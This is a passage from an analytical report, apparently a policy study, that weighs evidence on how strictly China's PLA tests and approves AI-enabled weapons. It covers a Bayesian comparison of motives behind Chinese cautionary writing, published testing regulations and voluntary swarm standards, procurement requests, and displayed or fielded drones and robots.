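The method is the same as for the invitation to watch drone trials, but with three observations and three readings, each starting with a probability of one third. An observation's likelihood under a reading is the probability of that observation if the reading is true.

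Cautionary writing appears mostly in Chinese-language venues. Worried officers and fundraisers would both write for Chinese colleagues, so the likelihood of this pattern is 0.8 under each of those readings. It is 0.3 under the signaling reading, because a government addressing foreigners would usually choose a more visible outlet, although propaganda specialists do publish in Chinese.

Authors often pair a complaint with a request for research. If the complaint is advocacy, this pairing is almost certain, with a probability of 0.9. The probability is 0.5 under restraint, because an honest engineer would often request research too, and 0.3 under signaling, because a diplomat rarely needs to.

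The PLA also buys AI prototypes quickly, often allowing suppliers three to six months. A careful army might do this to find out what works before committing, but it would be somewhat less likely to hurry, so the estimated likelihood of such quick buying is 0.4 under the restraint reading. It is 0.6 under signaling, where nothing holds the buyers back, and 0.5 under advocacy, which has almost no bearing on buyers.

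| | Restraint | Signaling | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chinese-language venues | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Complaints paired with requests | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Fast prototype buying | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product of the three likelihoods | 0.160 | 0.054 | 0.360 |
| Probability after the evidence | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.627 |
| Chance of a strict standard if the reading is true | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

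The products add up to 0.574. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities, after the evidence, of about 0.28 for restraint, 0.09 for signaling and 0.63 for advocacy. The starting probabilities cancel because they are equal.

Before any evidence, the forecast probability of a strict standard is the average of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.53. After an analyst reads hundreds of articles and thousands of buying notices, it is 0.279 × 0.8 + 0.094 × 0.3 + 0.627 × 0.5, or 0.56, an increase of only three percentage points.

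He has learned a good deal about the authors' motives, since advocacy is now almost seven times as probable as signaling. But advocacy is the least informative reading about testing standards. Engineers need grants in strict armies and in lax ones, so he puts the chance of a strict standard under advocacy at 0.5, close to the 0.53 from which the forecast began. The venues alone raise the forecast to 0.59, because they count against signaling, the reading under which a strict standard is least likely. The requests and the fast buying then shift weight from restraint to advocacy and bring the forecast back down to 0.56.

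The forecast depends most on the 0.5 chance of a strict standard under advocacy. Someone who thinks programme offices generally ignore their researchers might put that chance at 0.3, which lowers the forecast to 0.44. Someone who thinks an army paying for test research probably means to use it might choose 0.7, which raises the forecast to 0.69. Changing a likelihood matters less. If a careful army would hardly ever buy prototypes in a hurry, and the likelihood of such purchases under restraint is cut from 0.4 to 0.1, the probability of restraint falls from 0.28 to 0.09, but the forecast drops only to 0.50. No Chinese journal article shows how strict the buyers are when researchers are looking for money, which is what the 0.5 estimates.

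The method also multiplies the likelihoods as if the observations were independent. But the Chinese journals that project offices read are also the natural place to ask for projects, so including both the venues and the requests partly counts the same fact twice. Leaving out the venues returns the forecast to 0.53. The method also treats the readings as mutually exclusive, although several can be true at once. The 0.63 is therefore best understood as the chance that advocacy explains more of the writing than restraint or signaling does.

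### Observations that would settle it

Some evidence would show why Chinese authors write as they do, while other evidence would show what the PLA requires of its weapons, whatever the authors' motives.

| Observation | What it would show | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes whose authors complained win contracts for the remedies more often than similar institutes whose authors did not | Advocacy | Any researcher with the articles and the contract notices |
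| Warnings in *PLA Daily* rise in the weeks around summits and then fall back | Signaling | Any researcher with the newspaper's archive |
| A binding rule sets pass marks for AI weapons and lets testers refuse one | A strict written standard | PLA officials; outsiders if someone publishes or leaks it |
| A weapon fails a realistic trial, and the PLA either delays it or accepts it anyway | The standard in practice | Testers and programme offices; sometimes foreign intelligence services |
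| An officer loses his post for accepting an unproven weapon | That haste has a price | Discipline inspectors; the public, if the ministry gives the reason |
| Trial records of AI weapons that China exports | How Chinese makers test, at least for customers | The buyers' armed forces |

The contract comparison can be done with public information. CSET identified 1,560 organizations that won at least one AI-related PLA contract in 2023 or 2024. The papers Bresnick reviewed date from 2020 to 2022, so the complaints came before the awards, as the advocacy reading requires. The comparison group is essential, because a large institute wins contracts whatever its engineers publish. Even a clear result would barely change the forecast, because it would only make the advocacy reading more likely than it already is.

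Foreign intelligence services are better placed to learn about the standard itself. Morris, who has worked at RAND and the US Defense Department, thinks American classified intelligence on China is still strong and fills some of the gaps in open sources. He also warns that analysts can prefer secret material so much that it acts as "blinders". In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable weapon that circled the globe before coming down, and that its sophistication had surprised American intelligence officials. Foreign sensors can track a flight like that, but they cannot measure how often a drone's software mistakes a lorry for a tank. To learn that, a foreign service would need the trial report or someone who had read it.

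One such report would outweigh all the articles. Suppose, again for illustration, that a foreign intelligence service learns that the PLA held back a drone after it failed its jamming trials, and that the chance of learning this is 0.3 if the standard is strict and 0.05 if it is lax. The forecast would rise from 0.56 to nearly 0.9. If the service instead learned that the PLA had accepted the drone despite the failure, and the chance of learning that was 0.05 under a strict standard and 0.3 under a lax one, the forecast would fall below 0.2. An analyst could make either calculation without knowing why any Chinese author had written a warning.

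## How the PLA tests and approves weapons that use AI

The Central Military Commission has binding rules on testing weapons in general, but foreigners know them mainly from state news reports a few sentences long. Chinese engineers have published much more about how to test AI weapons, including formulas, but their proposals don't bind the PLA.

### The Commission's rules

China's regulations on testing and evaluating military equipment took effect on 10 February 2022. According to CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022), they have 56 articles in 11 chapters and are the "fundamental rule" for such testing and evaluation. The report says only that they cover the basic tasks, contents and management of testing. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, said China wants the regulations to improve the weapons it develops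 itself. An opinion piece in India's ThePrint described them as mainly about testing under combat conditions in varied terrain.

The Commission rewrote several related sets of rules in the same years, and their goals conflict. New procurement regulations took effect on 1 November 2021, and analysts cited in Global Times' *New regulations to provide PLA with rapid, combat-oriented equipment deliveries* expected the PLA to get the weapons it most needs faster. Interim rules on supervising contracts followed in March 2022, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment procurement contracts* (2022). Regulations on equipment research, in force since March 2025, cover quality control and acceptance and are meant to achieve high quality, efficiency and low cost together, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025).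 The reports don't explain what a programme office should do when a proper trial would make a weapon late.

The EurAsian Times, citing Xinhua, reported a requirement that all new weapons be able to respond to computerized and AI-driven warfare. This second-hand report concerns the warfare a weapon must face more than the software inside it, so a radar with no AI of its own could meet the requirement.

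### From the test range to the unit

Chinese weapons first go through performance trials, which check technical figures such as a camera's range. They then go through operational trials in realistic conditions, and finally an in-service assessment in the units that use them. The public summaries of the 2022 rules don't identify who decides whether a weapon moves from one step to the next.

Operational trials are supposed to show how well a weapon does its job as part of a larger force. They matter most for AI, because software that meets every technical requirement may still fail against an enemy who hides, jams and deceives. But Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote in *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法* that badly chosen indicators have turned some operational trials into little more than performance trials in extreme environments.

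If testers fly a reconnaissance drone through a sandstorm and measure how far its camera can see, they have repeated a performance trial in bad weather. An operational trial would measure whether a brigade using the drone found an enemy launcher and struck it before it moved. Cui and colleagues proposed breaking each mission into small tasks and deriving the indicators from those, and tried the method on a reconnaissance drone. They submitted the paper in April 2023, 14 months after the new regulations took effect, so if their description is fair, the regulations had not yet solved the problem. Their complaint is about weapons in general, not only those with AI.

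People who probably work on the test ranges were also unsatisfied. In *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave their address as a numbered postal branch in Jiuquan, a desert city in Gansu near China's oldest space launch centre. They expected groups of intelligent weapons to be hard to test because a group can behave in ways that its individual weapons don't. They proposed new indicators, new methods and an "intelligent" test range, and recommended research on test standards.

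These papers show that complaints about testing continued in engineering journals after 2022, though reviews of later Chinese military writing rarely mention them. This makes it unlikely that the PLA had solved the problem by 2025 and stopped discussing it, although Chinese testers may have better methods that they cannot publish.

### Military standards and what they fix

National military standards, known by the Chinese initials GJB, contain the detailed technical requirements. One that outsiders can read, GJB 3677B-2023, sets out how military representatives, the officers who check what arms firms deliver, should inspect new and repaired equipment. A bureau of the Commission's Equipment Development Department proposed the standard, and an army office that supervises military representatives drafted it. It covers the principles, scope, methods and procedure of inspection, and the 2023 edition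 added requirements for the paperwork.

This standard sets out an inspection process. Inspectors check the items listed in each weapon's product specification, so any pass mark for target recognition would presumably be in that document, which outsiders can't expect to see. The inspection also comes after the design is approved. It can show that a drone matches the approved design, but a matching drone will repeat any flaw in that design, such as mistaking tractors for tanks. A software update can also change how a drone chooses targets without changing any part that an inspector can measure.

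The PLA doesn't publish all its military standards, so it could have one in force for machine learning or autonomy that foreigners haven't read. The engineers' requests for research on standards suggest that any such rules were incomplete in 2025. These requests are only indirect evidence, because researchers ask for better standards even where some exist.

### Scoring a swarm

The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, published a series of standards for groups of uncrewed systems in September 2025. These are "group standards", which associations issue for voluntary use. They are not national military standards (GJBs) and do not bind the PLA. Two of them cover testing, and their drafters came from universities, research institutes and companies, including the drone maker Zhuhai Ziyan and an agricultural company from Zhejiang. Neither lists a PLA unit among its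 drafters, though one lists the China Flight Test Establishment.

The first, CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems: Effectiveness evaluation* (2025), divides a swarm's work into awareness, decisions, planning and motion control, and gives formulas for each. The table shows the formulas closest to a decision to attack.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Minimum suggested |
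|---|---|---|
| Target detection rate | Targets detected ÷ targets present | None |
| Target recognition rate | Targets correctly recognized ÷ targets present | None |
| Threat assessment confidence | Threat levels judged correctly ÷ all threat judgments | 0.8, as an example |
| Intent recognition rate | Enemy intentions correctly identified ÷ all actual intentions | None |
| Warning accuracy | Warnings that proved true ÷ all warnings issued | 0.8, as an example |

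The drafters give 0.8 as an illustration of the kind of threshold that industry standards use to decide whether a system is ready for combat, and nobody has to apply it.

The two target measures don't show what share of the objects marked as military are actually civilian. Suppose a test area contains 100 military vehicles and 900 civilian ones, and the software correctly marks 80 of the military vehicles but also marks 45 civilian ones. Its recognition rate is 80 / 100, or 0.8. The drafters also define overall accuracy as the share of all objects that the software sorts correctly. In this example, that is (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5 percent. But if a commander attacked all 125 vehicles that the software marked as military, 45 of them, or 36 percent, would be civilian.

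A score of 0.8 also means little without a minimum number of runs, which the drafters don't set. A system with a true success rate of 0.6 has about a one in six chance of succeeding in at least eight of ten runs, but almost no chance of succeeding in at least 80 of 100.

The final grade can hide a weakness. Testers combine all the measures into one score between 0 and 1, partly by entropy weighting, which gives more weight to the measures on which the tested systems differ most. If three swarms mistake lorries for tanks equally often, that measure gets a calculated weight of zero because it does not distinguish between them. The drafters also use experts' rankings of importance, which can restore some of the weight, but good formation flying can still offset poor recognition in the total score.

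The grading scale for swarms also has no failing grade. Scores from 0 to 0.35 are graded "simple intelligence", scores up to 0.75 "group collaboration", and higher scores "swarm intelligence". The scale could help a buyer compare products, but it gives a tester no grounds to reject one.

### Simulation first, then the field

In the companion standard, which has the same title and the subtitle "Verification testing", CICC sets out three stages. Testers first run the software in a simulated world, then connect real hardware to the simulation, and finally send real drones, vehicles or boats into the field. A swarm must pass a review before it moves to the next stage.

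The test conditions are fairly demanding. Testers should cover at least a clear day, rain at dusk and fog at night, along with loss of satellite navigation, the failure of individual vehicles and communication delays of up to two seconds. Field tests should add electronic jamming and camera interference. The drafters recognize the complaint that simulators make weapons look better than they are, since they want results compared across stages and weak points listed in the final report.

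But they set numerical limits only for the test instruments. Recorded data may lose no more than 1 percent, and clocks on different vehicles may differ by no more than ten milliseconds, but there is no numerical standard for how good the AI's recognition must be to pass the review. They also don't say who conducts the review or tell testers to keep the test images separate from the images used to train the software. Without that separation, a system can score well because it was trained on the test images.

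The text also contains mistakes that a tester would have to correct before using it. The drafters ask for the total number of targets present where the tester should record the number correctly recognized, and for the number of tasks completed where the tester should record the total number of targets. Following these instructions would produce a meaningless recognition rate, which suggests that nobody had used this part of the standard in a real trial before publication.

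Other Chinese proposals rely more heavily on computers. In *Intelligent Assessment Method for MAV/UAV Collaborative Combat Effectiveness* (2025), Zhao, Chen and colleagues at the Air Force Engineering University simulated crewed aircraft and drones jointly attacking ground targets. They trained a neural network on the results to predict how well a plan would work. Such a network can save planners time, but it also learns the simulator's errors.

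Cost is a strong reason to simulate. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024), who work at a numbered PLA unit in Beijing, report that testing a digital model of one piece of equipment was quicker and cheaper than trials with the real thing. They also propose repeated checks to make the model more credible. If the PLA keeps up those checks, it can test an AI weapon in far more situations than it could on a range. Skipping them to meet a deadline would produce many passing results but little knowledge of how the weapon behaves.

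In *Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System*, Peng, Ni and colleagues (2025) wrote that current methods for evaluating intelligent equipment fall short, and proposed a framework with six modules: safety, survival, performance, effectiveness, support and integration with other forces. The framework would evaluate safety separately, but it is a proposal in a journal on underwater drones, not a procedure that a programme office must follow.

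### Legal review of new weapons

China joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1983. Article 36 of the protocol requires members to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. It doesn't require them to publish these reviews, and most states keep them private. The state media summary of the 2022 test rules doesn't mention lawyers, but it covers 56 articles in only a few sentences, so the omission isn't evidence that the PLA skips the review. A mention wouldn't have shown that the review was strict, either.

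Legal review of an AI weapon depends on good testing. To judge whether a drone can lawfully operate near a town, a lawyer needs to know how often it mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, and whether it was tested around buses. In its 2022 UN paper on autonomous weapons, China requires "acceptable" ones to comply with the law of war. A programme office that recorded only a weapon's recognition rate could not show that the weapon complies.

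### Whether a tester can refuse a weapon

Zhou Chenming, a researcher at the Yuan Wang think tank in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that the main purpose of the 2022 rules was to let the PLA "make the final decision", because it is the consumer of the weapons. He said the PLA could also take the initiative in testing and even take part in development. If he is right, arms firms have less power to push through a weapon that doesn't work. But a service that has helped develop a drone, or promised it to the Commission by a certain date, has reasons to want it to pass.

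An April 2026 *PLA Daily* story, summarized in Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*, describes a firm's technician pressing for an easier test. A deputy brigade commander in the 82nd Group Army was testing uncrewed mine-clearing equipment on ground covered with barbed wire, obstacles and trenches. The technician, who had expected flat ground, quietly asked him to "ease up". The commander refused, explaining that equipment that passes an easier test may get soldiers killed.

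The newspaper chose this officer as a model, so the story shows how the PLA wants testers to behave, not how most of them do. It is better evidence of what goes wrong, because it mentions people punished for feasting with factory staff, showing favouritism and overlooking substandard equipment. The Takshashila Institution plausibly infers that the PLA has probably fielded equipment below combat standards. The story is also slight evidence of restraint, because it presents the officer's refusal to lower a test's standards as an example to the whole force.

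The model officer doesn't claim the power to stop a programme. If equipment fails, he says, "we continue to improve and upgrade it". The pressure he resists comes from a company technician, who offers dinner but has no authority over him. A general who had promised the equipment for next year's exercise would be much harder to refuse. The punishments in the story were for corrupt favours, so they would not apply to an honest officer who accepted an unproven drone because his superiors were in a hurry.

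Corruption has reached the top of the system that sets the standards. From 2017 to 2022, Li Shangfu headed the Equipment Development Department, which is responsible for buying weapons and setting the standards for testing them. He then became defence minister, but he lost that post in October 2023, and the Party expelled him in June 2024 for taking and giving bribes. His case doesn't show that he approved any weapon that should have failed its tests, and the investigation shows that the Party will punish corruption in procurement.

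The purges that followed may have made it harder for officers to reject a weapon. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and that acting officers fill nearly half. An acting chief who hopes for confirmation has little reason to hold up a weapon that Xi wants, but he may also fear that investigators will later ask why he approved a bad one. Nobody outside the PLA knows which motive is stronger, and the answer may differ between an army brigade testing mine-clearers and an institute testing missiles for a war over Taiwan.

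### How much the warnings changed

The table compares common warnings by Chinese authors with the two published CICC standards to check whether the warnings reached the people who write test procedures.

| Warning in Chinese military writing | Provision in the two standards |
|---|---|
| China lacks standards for testing intelligent weapons | Formulas and a three-stage procedure, both voluntary |
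| Drones that work alone may fail as a swarm | Trials with groups from two to more than 20, and measures of coordination |
| Enemies will jam and deceive the software | Jamming, false data and disguised intentions in trials |
| Nobody can test every situation | A minimum set of conditions, with no estimate of what remains untested |
| Officers can't see why the software reached its result | No measure |
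| A person must be able to stop the weapon | No measure |

The technical complaints clearly have parallels in the standards. This doesn't prove that the warnings caused the standards, since engineers everywhere test in simulation before field trials, and a growing drone industry would want common measures anyway. The drafters' employers may also profit from the work, as the advocacy reading predicts.

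The last row is harder to explain if the PLA intends to act on its stated caution. *PLA Daily* and Chinese diplomats have insisted on human control for years, and it would be easy to test whether an officer can stop a weapon. In 100 trials under jamming, an officer could order a swarm to break off its attack while testers recorded how often it stopped and how many seconds it took. CICC's standard measures how quickly a swarm replans its route, how well it saves energy and how soon it repairs its network, but not whether it stops when ordered. Another standard in the series, or a secret military one, may cover this.

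The public record doesn't show whether the warnings had any effect on the PLA's binding rules. The PLA hasn't published pass marks for its tests, but this is weak evidence either way, since strict armies keep theirs secret too. The voluntary standards make good testing slightly more likely, because a programme office that wants to test a swarm properly no longer has to invent the method, but an office in a hurry can ignore them.

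## What the PLA buys and puts into service

What the PLA orders and issues to its units is better evidence of its practice than a voluntary test standard, which a programme office can ignore. The orders are easier to study than what reaches units because PLA buyers publish requests for proposal, notices describing what they want suppliers to build. The buyers asked for AI in thousands of the requests from 2023 and 2024.

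### Nine thousand requests

CSET's February 2026 study of this material, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, covers more than 9,000 requests. The researchers used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out the AI-related documents from a larger collection of procurement documents. The model also translated the documents and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese text.

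The researchers define "AI-related" broadly, to include anything that may involve AI software, hardware that could support it, or the collection and labeling of data, so smart manufacturing and virtual reality count. They also kept doubtful cases, such as satellite-tracking "algorithms" that may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The 9,000 requests therefore include far fewer than 9,000 AI weapons. The researchers did not count requests by task because many are vague or cover several tasks.

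Most of the targeting requests are for finding, locating and tracking targets on land, at sea and in space. The PLA wants software that spots camouflaged people, helps missiles separate targets from background clutter, and recognizes submarines from sonar data. Chinese engineers had listed clutter and underwater data among the difficulties they described in their journals, so the PLA is at least paying for work on problems its researchers have raised.

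Other requests are for decision support, meaning software that advises commanders. One is for predictions of how certain types of events will develop. Another is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA has also asked suppliers to install models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether any request led to a working product, whether a unit adopted one, or how any of the products performed in trials. They saw no classified requests and none for major weapons, and they left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies. They therefore know more about the software around weapons than about weapons that choose their own targets, which worry Chinese authors most.

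### What the requests demand

Some requests set numerical requirements, most clearly those for cameras that guard military bases. The PLA asked for an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and for cameras that could recognize a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97 percent accuracy. One request was for cameras that detect people and small drones more than three kilometres away, and another was for a system that tracks at least 350 vehicles in real time. A buyer of software for detecting deepfakes (AI-made fake images and recordings) also asked for three benchmark datasets, which could be used to check whether the software worked.

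None of the targeting requests that CSET describes specifies an error rate or a test condition such as jamming or bad weather. One requires communications of "high reliability" but gives no figure. But CSET sometimes classified an unclear request as targeting because it required unusually good data, so some requests contain quality requirements that the study doesn't reproduce. The requests are no longer online, so other analysts can't search them for pass marks.

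Buyers can set strict figures for cameras partly because cameras are easy to test. If a device makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million therefore takes about 30 million captures without an error, which a camera maker can run on stored images. Thirty missile launches without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. A missing figure in a request for missile software may reflect this difficulty as much as carelessness by the buyer.

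The condition that CSET reports most often concerns the supplier. Many requests accept bids only from companies that have operated for at least three years, but an established company can still deliver software that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship.

### Why fast prototypes fit both standards

Many of the requests allow only three to six months for delivery, and most have small budgets. The researchers interpret this as experimentation by a buyer that probably expects little from any single project. The deadline is for the prototype, after which the PLA could test the product for years or issue it the next week.

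If ten firms each delivered ship-recognition software after four months, a strict buyer would try all ten on new images from rough seas with jamming, reject most of them and spend two years improving the best. A lax buyer would install whichever did best in the first demonstration. Both buyers could have published the same request, so the request alone doesn't show how strictly the software will be tested.

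A quick comparison can also mislead the buyer. If he tries each of the ten products on only 20 images, and all of them are really right 70 percent of the time, there is about a two in three chance that at least one will get 17 or more right by luck. He would then think he had found a product with 85 percent accuracy. A second test on fresh images would usually expose the mistake, and an army needs that test more when it compares more prototypes.

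Later purchases could show how strict a buyer the PLA is. A strict buyer would pay for trials or repeat a request with tougher requirements, while a lax one might order hundreds of copies soon after the prototype arrived. Nobody has published a comparison of purchases along these lines. It would matter most for suppliers from outside the traditional arms industry, because they are less likely to have their own test ranges or military data and the PLA would have to do more of the testing itself. An earlier CSET study counted 764 contracts won by such suppliers, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China’s army to rival the US*.

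### Software for officers whom leaders distrust

In March 2026 the same three researchers argued more boldly in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs) that China's political and military leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that it will be overmatched in a fast-moving war. They wrote that decision-support software might make up for the officers' lack of battle experience, and that the PLA "may be tempted" to use it as an alternative to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

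CSET presents the leaders' distrust of their officers as a fact, but says only that software may replace the officers' judgment. The requests are poor evidence for either claim, since those CSET quotes describe what the software should do, not what is wrong with the officers who would use it. *PLA Daily* still insists that the commander decides.

If the researchers are right about the distrust, it could lead the PLA to accept less accurate advisory software. Suppose staff officers judge an enemy's intentions correctly half the time, and the software does so 60 percent of the time in trials. A leader who distrusts those officers has good reason to field it, but an army whose officers were right 75 percent of the time would reject it. The weaker officers are also less likely to notice when the software is wrong. The researchers warn that relying too heavily on such systems could lead the PLA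 to misread military and diplomatic signals, and that an enemy could feed the systems false information through social media.

The article goes beyond its evidence in one place, claiming that "the PLA is delivering" when the example that follows is of drone swarms that the PLA "is developing". The same researchers wrote in their February study that they couldn't measure adoption. They also argue that fast prototyping will help the PLA learn even if some systems fail. That justifies buying unreliable prototypes, but not issuing them to troops.

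### From display to service

Evidence about the weapons themselves comes mostly from state television, parades, airshows and foreign analysts. The table separates four kinds of evidence: that China has displayed a system, tested it, delivered it to units, or used it in an exercise. Use in an exercise doesn't prove delivery, because a unit can borrow a prototype.

| System | Displayed | Tested | Delivered | Used in exercises | Autonomy |
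|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas swarm, up to 96 drones | Launch vehicle, 2024 airshow | Test range, shown March 2026 | No public evidence | No public evidence | Said to identify and strike targets itself |
| Defence university's swarm, over 200 drones | State television, January 2026 | Yes, reportedly under jamming | No public evidence | No public evidence | Drones share out tasks among themselves |
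| J-6 fighters converted to attack drones | Changchun airshow, 2025 | No public evidence | Over 200 converted | No public evidence | Automatic flight control |
| FH-97A combat drone | Airshows, 2022 and 2026 | Flight tests | Unconfirmed | No public evidence | Unclear |
| Sharp Claw and Mule-200 ground robots | Sharp Claw at the 2014 Zhuhai airshow | No public evidence | 208 to units in Tibet, reported for 2022 | No public evidence | Unclear |
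| Robot dogs and other ground robots | State media | No public evidence | Unclear | City-fighting drill, April 2026 | Unclear |
| Language models for staff work | No public evidence | No public evidence | Requested; delivery unconfirmed | No public evidence | Advice only, as far as the requests show |

The boldest claims about drone swarms concern Atlas, a system made by the state electronics group CETC. *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), a CCTV+ state television report of 25 March, shows Atlas picking out the command vehicle from three similar-looking targets on a test range and launching drones that hit it. An engineer says beforehand that the strike will be "autonomous", and the report doesn't mention anyone approving the target. A random choice would have been right one time in three, and state television was unlikely to broadcast a miss.

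CETC's engineers also claim that the drones can finish the mission together "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). If so, an officer couldn't call them back once the enemy had jammed the link. Under China's 2022 UN paper, people must be able to suspend an "acceptable" autonomous weapon at any time. The drones would fail that condition unless they were programmed to break off when they lost contact.

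In January 2026 state television showed a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch 14*, report that the software divides tasks among the drones and switches them between scouting, diversion and attack. An article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *200 طائرة في شبكة واحدة… الصين تفتح باب "الحرب الآلية"*, adds that the test included deliberate jamming and that the drones carried on after losing contact with the operator. Chinese testers had asked for trials of this kind. But the university hasn't published how often the drones failed, and the trial tested the swarm's coordination more than its ability to recognize targets.

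*Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, notes that AI-enabled swarms have not been widely used in the war in Ukraine or the recent conflicts in the Middle East. The PLA had invested in swarms before 2022, and ISW thinks this investment shapes how the PLA interprets those wars. ISW also argues that Xi's purges make it risky for officers to change course.

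ISW thinks the PLA would probably use swarms to overwhelm air defences in Taiwan or at American bases so its missiles could get through. To do this, the drones mainly have to launch reliably and reach the area in large numbers. The PLA could reasonably field them with poor target recognition, although this would be far more dangerous near a city than over an isolated radar station.

The September 2025 parade included at least four drones that state television described as capable of stealth strikes and autonomous coordination. At the Zhuhai airshow in December 2026, the FH-97A carried air force markings, but these don't confirm that it has entered service or finished operational testing, according to UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* (2026), which relays The War Zone's reporting. The navy included the WZ-2 uncrewed helicopter in its own display, according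 to Global Times' *PLA Navy to debut JL-15 trainer aircraft, WZ-2 unmanned helicopter at Airshow* (2026). That is better evidence than markings that a military branch has the aircraft, but not of how much the aircraft does by itself.

China also uses the Zhuhai show to draw foreign attention to its weapons. HotNews.ro's *China se pregătește să își etaleze roboții-soldați și cele mai moderne avioane* reports that Collin Koh, a security researcher in Singapore, told Reuters that strategic signaling is an extremely important element of the show. An exhibit can serve that purpose by frightening a rival, even if its software doesn't work.

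The navy's new assault ship *Sichuan*, which has a catapult for launching drones, began sea trials in November 2025. Photographs from February 2026 show it with what ISW thinks was a GJ-21, a large stealth drone. ISW's *China-Taiwan Update, August 7, 2026* (2026) reports that state footage from August shows the crew testing the catapult. Public evidence therefore suggests that the ship and aircraft were still in trials.

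Reuters reported in March 2026 that China had also converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones. Their automatic flight control is a much simpler form of autonomy than recognizing a target. If this pattern holds more widely, the PLA is fielding simple autonomy in quantity while still only demonstrating the more complex kind. We would expect this under the restraint reading, but also if the PLA hadn't yet got the complex kind to work.

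**Ground robots.** The best evidence of delivery is Lin and Lin's *淺析中共地面無人戰鬥車發展對我防衛作戰之啟示*, an article by two officers on the Taiwanese defence ministry's site. It reports that in 2022 China issued 88 Sharp Claw and 120 Mule-200 vehicles to troops in Tibet, near the Indian border, and that combat units had so far received only small numbers. Lin and Lin also write that an operator sets a ground robot's patrol route in peacetime, and that in war the robot sends live pictures back to a control centre. This suggests close supervision, but they were describing ground robots in general.

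In April 2026, drones, robot dogs and ground vehicles led an assault on a mock city, according to CGTN's *Chinese army tests human-unmanned team tactics in urban warfare drill* (2026). CGTN doesn't explain who chose the targets or controlled the weapons. State media have also shown groups of ground robots armed with guns or grenade launchers. According to CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, PLA-linked researchers are studying deadly autonomous swarms that would fight in cities with minimal human oversight, but this research isn't evidence that the robots in the drill worked that way.

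Much of the PLA's ordinary drone work is more modest. Exovera's *PLA Services Articles Published in June 2025* (2025), a digest of the PLA's own reporting, lists drones that guided fire onto targets, carried spare parts to damaged equipment, checked soldiers' camouflage and inspected aircraft before takeoff. None of these jobs requires a drone that picks its own targets.

There is plenty of demand for language models in PLA staff work, but hardly any public evidence that they have been delivered. PLA officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields in training, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article. The closest thing to staff software on display is Hongshan, a system for managing mixed groups of drones, ground vehicles and boats. Its maker, part of the state aerospace group CASC, says it uses AI to generate strike plans, according to Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous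 mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (2026). The company rates Hongshan as comparable to foreign systems, but the newspaper doesn't report any independent test or PLA customer.

The South China Morning Post reports that China's military has said it uses AI on several weapon platforms. But a Chinese expert cited in Guo's *国防支出首提“智能化”* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language *Global Times*, said that intelligentization had only just begun. He was explaining why the 2026 defence budget had named it as a priority for the first time, and said the PLA had largely completed mechanization and made important progress on informatization.

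### The warning of May 2026

In May 2026 *PLA Daily* admitted that some units were not ready for the equipment they had, according to a *South China Morning Post* report that The Star reprinted as *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* The PLA had gradually distributed a series of new weapons, many of them uncrewed or "intelligent", but some soldiers had limited trust in the systems and coordinated badly with them. Some units hadn't studied how the equipment worked, and others kept it locked away as "treasured assets".

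The locked-up drones are the clearest public sign that the PLA has delivered equipment before its troops were ready to use it. But the article doesn't name the units or estimate how many have the problem. It also concerns the readiness of the troops, which is separate from the standard a weapon must meet before fielding, because an army can test a drone thoroughly and then issue it to soldiers who have never flown one.

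The soldiers may distrust the equipment because they don't know it well, as the newspaper implies when it blames training and study, or because it has worked poorly. According to the Takshashila Institution, the uncrewed mine-clearers that the 82nd Group Army was testing in April 2026 had trouble communicating in difficult terrain and coordinating with crewed vehicles. Soldiers issued machines with those faults would be right to distrust them, and more training wouldn't fix the communication problems.

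*PLA Daily* told commanders to use the equipment boldly and to train in complicated environments and high-intensity conditions. A commander may keep a drone locked away out of laziness or fear of being blamed for an accident, but the newspaper treats his hesitation as a fault either way. That counts against the restraint reading, under which the institution should sometimes praise an officer for refusing to use a system he doesn't trust. In the newspaper's defence, hard training is also how a unit discovers that a weapon doesn't work.

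The Hong Kong paper called the warning rare, but military newspapers often admit to problems in units. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025) found that army articles regularly described a unit's problem and how the unit had "solved" it, but never how the solution had been added to guidance for the whole force. Many of the problems had lasted for years. A published admission is therefore a poor guide to whether the PLA will slow its deliveries.

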